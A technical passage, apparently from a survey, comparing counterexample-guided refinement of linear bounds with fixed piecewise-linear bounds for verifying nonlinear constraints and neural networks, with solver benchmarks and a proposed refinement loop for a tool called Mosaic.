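Suppose the linear solver chooses x = 2 and y = 3 but gives their product the value 5. To exclude this, take any point (a, b). If x ≥ a and y ≥ b, neither factor of (x − a)(y − b) is negative, so

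xy − bx − ay + ab ≥ 0, which means xy ≥ bx + ay − ab.

At the point (2, 3), the lemma is:

if x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 3, then xy ≥ 3x + 2y − 6.

For x = 2 and y = 3 the right-hand side is 6, so the product can no longer be 5. If the solver had chosen 7 instead, the method would need an upper bound. When x ≥ 2 and y ≤ 3, the factors x − 2 and y − 3 have opposite signs or one is zero, which gives xy ≤ 3x + 2y − 6. The product minus either bound is (x − 2)(y − 3), so the bounds are exact wherever x = 2 or y = 3 and become looser away from those lines. At x = 4 and y = 5, the lower bound is 16 and the true product is 20.

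The condition before "then" is the lemma's guard. The lower bound on x² needs no guard, because (x − a)² is never negative, so x² ≥ 2ax − a² everywhere. The upper bound is a chord, which is valid only between its endpoints, so it needs a guard. Cimatti and colleagues treat functions such as sine and the exponential similarly. Each time they need a chord at a new point, they draw one from it to the nearest earlier point on each side.

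The braking controller that has no margin at a speed of 40 shows how well this can work. It brakes at a gap of g(v) = 8 + 0.8·max(0, v − 40). Let s stand for v², so that a violation is g(v) < s/200, and start with a single chord, s ≤ 100v. The linear solver might return v = 40 and s = 2,000, although the true square is 1,600. The method then adds two chords:

- If v is between 0 and 40, then s ≤ 40v.
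- If v is between 40 and 100, then s ≤ 140v − 4,000.

At speeds up to 40, a violation requires s > 1,600, which the first chord rules out. Above 40, it requires s > 160v − 4,800, which the second chord allows only at speeds below 40. The proof therefore finishes after one refinement, provided the chords have no safety gap.

But the result depends on which point the solver returns. If it returns v = 39, the new chords leave a false solution at v = 40. A solver that kept returning speeds just below 40 would never finish.

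### How these lemmas compare with bounds computed in advance

Mosaic's bounds are valid only within the range R. A guarded lemma includes its own conditions, so it is true for all real numbers, and the method also works for unbounded variables.

Lemmas are also easy to share across cases. In an earlier example, a per-case method used the tangent p ≥ 0.3v − 4.5 in one case and p ≥ 0.7v − 24.5 in another. Both lines lie below the braking curve at every speed, so as shared lemmas they would apply in both cases. The smallest gap allowed at a speed of 40 in the second case would then rise from 3.5 to 7.5.

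Adding lemmas on demand doesn't necessarily produce fewer atoms. The lemmas at a point (a, b) compare x with a and y with b. After m points, these comparisons can divide the inputs into (m + 1)² boxes, while dividing each axis into n pieces in advance produces n². A refinement loop therefore creates fewer boxes only if it succeeds with fewer than n − 1 points. A solver that decides atoms only when needed may never visit most of the boxes, but Mosaic would list every feasible one.

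The loop's biggest disadvantage is that it may not end. The equation x² = 2 has only irrational solutions, but a linear solver returns fractions. Each lemma excludes some fractions near √2 but never all of them, so a loop that accepts only exact solutions runs forever. The algorithm of Cimatti and colleagues stops when it exhausts its time, memory or iteration budget. Mosaic's exact filter avoids this problem, at least in theory.

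### Results without a network

In tests by Cimatti and colleagues, their solver decided more problems than the interval-based solvers dReal and iSAT3 and the theorem prover MetiTarski. As *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics* (2026) points out, MetiTarski relies only on the bounds that the user supplies at the start. But it also uses a different proof method, so the solver's advantage over MetiTarski can't be credited to refinement alone.

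Dančo, Chvalovský and Janota (2026), in *Revisiting Incremental Linearization for Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic*, provide newer figures for problems whose variables are whole numbers. Their solver, qfn2l, adds chord lemmas for powers such as x³. MathSAT uses an older set of lemmas for products. Each solver had three minutes per problem:

| Solver | All problems (25,444) | Mathematical problems (1,100) |
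|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 19,205 (75%) | 118 (11%) |
| MathSAT | 16,377 (64%) | 171 (16%) |
| Yices 2 | 15,853 (62%) | 119 (11%) |
| qfn2l | 14,086 (55%) | 586 (53%) |
| cvc5 | 12,996 (51%) | 157 (14%) |

Many of the mathematical problems involve finding three integers whose cubes have a given sum. For a sum of 79, qfn2l found −19, 35 and −33 in about 20 seconds, while the other four solvers timed out. Dančo and colleagues attribute qfn2l's lead on the mathematical problems to the chord lemmas, so the choice of lemma can matter as much as the loop.

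Some of qfn2l's other lemmas hold only for whole numbers, so they would not help with speeds and distances. One, for example, states that no square lies strictly between 4 and 9. The results are also weak evidence about performance on networks. MathSAT came second overall here but timed out on both cruise-control networks, where it also had to handle the ReLU units.

### Refinement inside a network verifier

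Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, applied the same idea to smooth activation functions. They wanted to prove that an image classifier gives the same answer when, for example, fog or a change in brightness alters the image. A second network generates the altered images, and its last layer has one sigmoid unit per output value, or 784 for a small picture of a digit. (A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.)

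One form of counterexample-guided refinement first encloses each sigmoid between two straight lines and runs the verifier Marabou. If Marabou returns a counterexample in which a unit's output isn't the sigmoid of its input, the method adds a bound with two segments that meet on the curve at that input.

Suppose a sigmoid unit's input ranges from −4 to 4, and the counterexample gives it an output of 0.7 at input 0, where the true output is 0.5. One suitable upper bound is the chord 0.5 + 0.12x for negative x and the tangent 0.5 + 0.25x for positive x. This bound excludes the false output and stays on or above the sigmoid over the whole range, so it remains valid in every branch of the search.

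Wu and colleagues added refinement to PRIMA, which was then one of the most precise ways of bounding groups of units together. On four sigmoid networks, it raised the number of verified images:

| Network | PRIMA | With refinement | Average time per verified image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers of 100 units | 52 | 65 | 107 s → 120 s |
| 9 layers of 100 units | 57 | 96 | 136 s → 324 s |
| 6 layers of 200 units | 65 | 75 | 198 s → 261 s |
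| Convolutional | 56 | 63 | 101 s → 158 s |

Another test separates the effect of refinement from that of ordinary search. It measured the largest distortion of a digit for which the verifier could still prove the answer correct. For the smallest pair of networks, the average was 0.104 with straight lines alone, 0.139 when Marabou also split the ReLU units, and 0.157 with refinement. So about two-thirds of the improvement came from splitting ReLU units.

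Wu and colleagues also tried giving every sigmoid upper and lower bounds with two or three evenly spaced segments from the start. This version could prove significantly less than the one that refined bounds on demand, and three segments beat two on only one of six sets of networks. The experiment is the closest available test of fixed against on-demand bounds in a network verifier, but its networks have hundreds of sigmoids, most of which probably never need a tighter bound. A safety specification may have only a few nonlinear atoms, in which case refining them selectively would help less.

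Adding bounds too slowly is also a problem, because the verifier has to run again after each round. Wu and colleagues allowed 30 new bounds in the first round and doubled the limit each time. In a small test with slower growth, they solved all ten digit problems with a first-round limit of 10 and seven with a limit of 50. On colour images, they solved nine out of ten problems with either limit, but the higher one cut the average time from 77 to 38 seconds.

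These comparisons are with tools from 2021 and 2022. α,β-CROWN has since gained GenBaB, which splits the ranges of smooth units instead of adding shared bounds. The two approaches would need a new comparison.

### Evidence from optimisation

Mixed-integer nonlinear optimisation means finding the best solution that satisfies nonlinear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. The standard method, spatial branch-and-bound, splits the variables' ranges into parts and computes new bounds for each, much like per-box approximation. Braun and Burlacu (2023), in *Benchmarking Piecewise Linear Reformulations for MINLPs*, describe a reasonable alternative, which is to replace the nonlinear functions with piecewise-linear bounds and solve the resulting mixed-integer linear program.

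*Clash of MINLP Relaxations* (Göß, 2026) tested fixed bounds on 150 problems from a public library. The solver SCIP ran on each problem in its original form and with piecewise-linear bounds at several error tolerances, for up to four hours per run. At a tolerance of 1, a few pieces were enough and the piecewise-linear versions were easy to solve. At tolerances of 0.01 and 0.0001, SCIP was almost always fastest on the original problem.

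Göß suggests this is because SCIP refines its own bounds locally as it searches, while the fixed bounds add a yes/no variable for nearly every piece. Tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 requires about ten times as many pieces.

Fixed bounds do better when an estimate is enough. *Building Formulations for Piecewise Linear Relaxations of Nonlinear Functions* (Lyu and Hicks, 2023) reports that fixed bounds can provide strong limits on the best possible value in about a tenth of the time. Verification often needs only such a limit, because the exact value of the smallest possible safety margin doesn't matter if it is provably above zero.

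Other methods refine piecewise-linear bounds step by step. *Global Optimization Algorithm for Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programs with Trigonometric Functions* (2025) solves a linear version of the problem to bound the best value, then looks for a solution to the original problem. If that solution's value is too far from the bound, the algorithm divides some of the pieces and repeats. *An Adaptive, Multivariate Partitioning Algorithm for Global Optimization of Nonconvex Programs* (Nagarajan, Lu and colleagues, 2017) chooses the divisions adaptively to keep each linear program relatively small. *Solving Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programs using Adaptively Refined Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2017) proves that this kind of refinement loop converges for continuous functions on bounded ranges, provided one can compute each function's maximum.

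This evidence favours local refinement when high precision is needed, but it only partly applies to networks. Göß approximated exponentials, logarithms, sines and cosines and left quadratic terms to SCIP, so the test would not have approximated the braking condition. A network also adds many ReLU units, and in Sidrane and colleagues' experiments these affected the difficulty much more than the pieces of the bounds did. Using fewer pieces would then help less, and each extra round of refinement could repeat a slow search of the network.

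### What a refinement loop for Mosaic would need

A refinement loop could tighten Mosaic's bounds before the exact solver checks any false alarms. For example, if one chord and one tangent bound the cruise control's two-part rule, the band between them covers 10.9% of the square region of speeds and gaps.

A network that brakes at 50 when the speed is 80 and the gap is 36 raises a false alarm in this band. Two chords that meet the curve at a speed of 80 give a new lemma:

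if p ≥ 0.4v and p ≥ 0.9v − 40, then p ≥ v²/200.

The lemma is true throughout R, so adding it to the query doesn't change the set of solutions, and Mosaic could later delete it without changing the set either. A line fitted only to the false alarm could remove real violations elsewhere.

The new lines divide the band into three parts:

| Part of the band | Share of the square | What the bounds now settle |
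|---|---|---|
| p ≥ 0.4v and p ≥ 0.9v − 40 | 4.0% | atom true |
| p ≥ 0.4v and p < 0.9v − 40 | 1.0% | undecided |
| p < 0.4v | 5.9% | undecided |

The false alarm disappears because it lies in the first part, where only accelerating counts as a violation. The three parts don't overlap, because any two of them lie on opposite sides of one of the new lines.

Mosaic should make these cuts only in the band. If it added the new atoms to the whole query and listed the cells again, the line p = 0.9v − 40 would also cut the cell below the tangent, where the atom is already known to be false. The waste grows with the number of cells. Twenty lines can divide a plane into 211 cells, and another line crosses at most 21 of them, so starting again would repeat the work for at least 190 unchanged cells.

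Earlier results remain useful even in a cell that a new line cuts. If the verifier has proved the whole cell safe, both parts are safe. If it has found counterexample regions, the network is still affine on each of them. Mosaic can add the new line to a region's inequalities and solve a small linear program to check whether a possible violation remains, without sending the inputs through the network again.

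Mosaic could keep the completeness theorem by limiting the number of lemmas per cell and then using the exact filter as before. The number of cells would stay finite, and the exact solver would still decide any cases the lemmas did not resolve.

It isn't clear that such a loop would be faster. On the four-layer cruise-control network, a rough estimate put the saving from each avoided false region at 0.037 seconds. One exact check dismisses a whole region, while a lemma is certain to exclude only a single false point. To be worthwhile, a lemma would therefore have to remove many neighbouring regions or spare the verifier part of its search. To shorten the search, Mosaic would have to interrupt nnenum after the first few false alarms, before nnenum had listed every region in the cell. No published experiment appears to have tested this.
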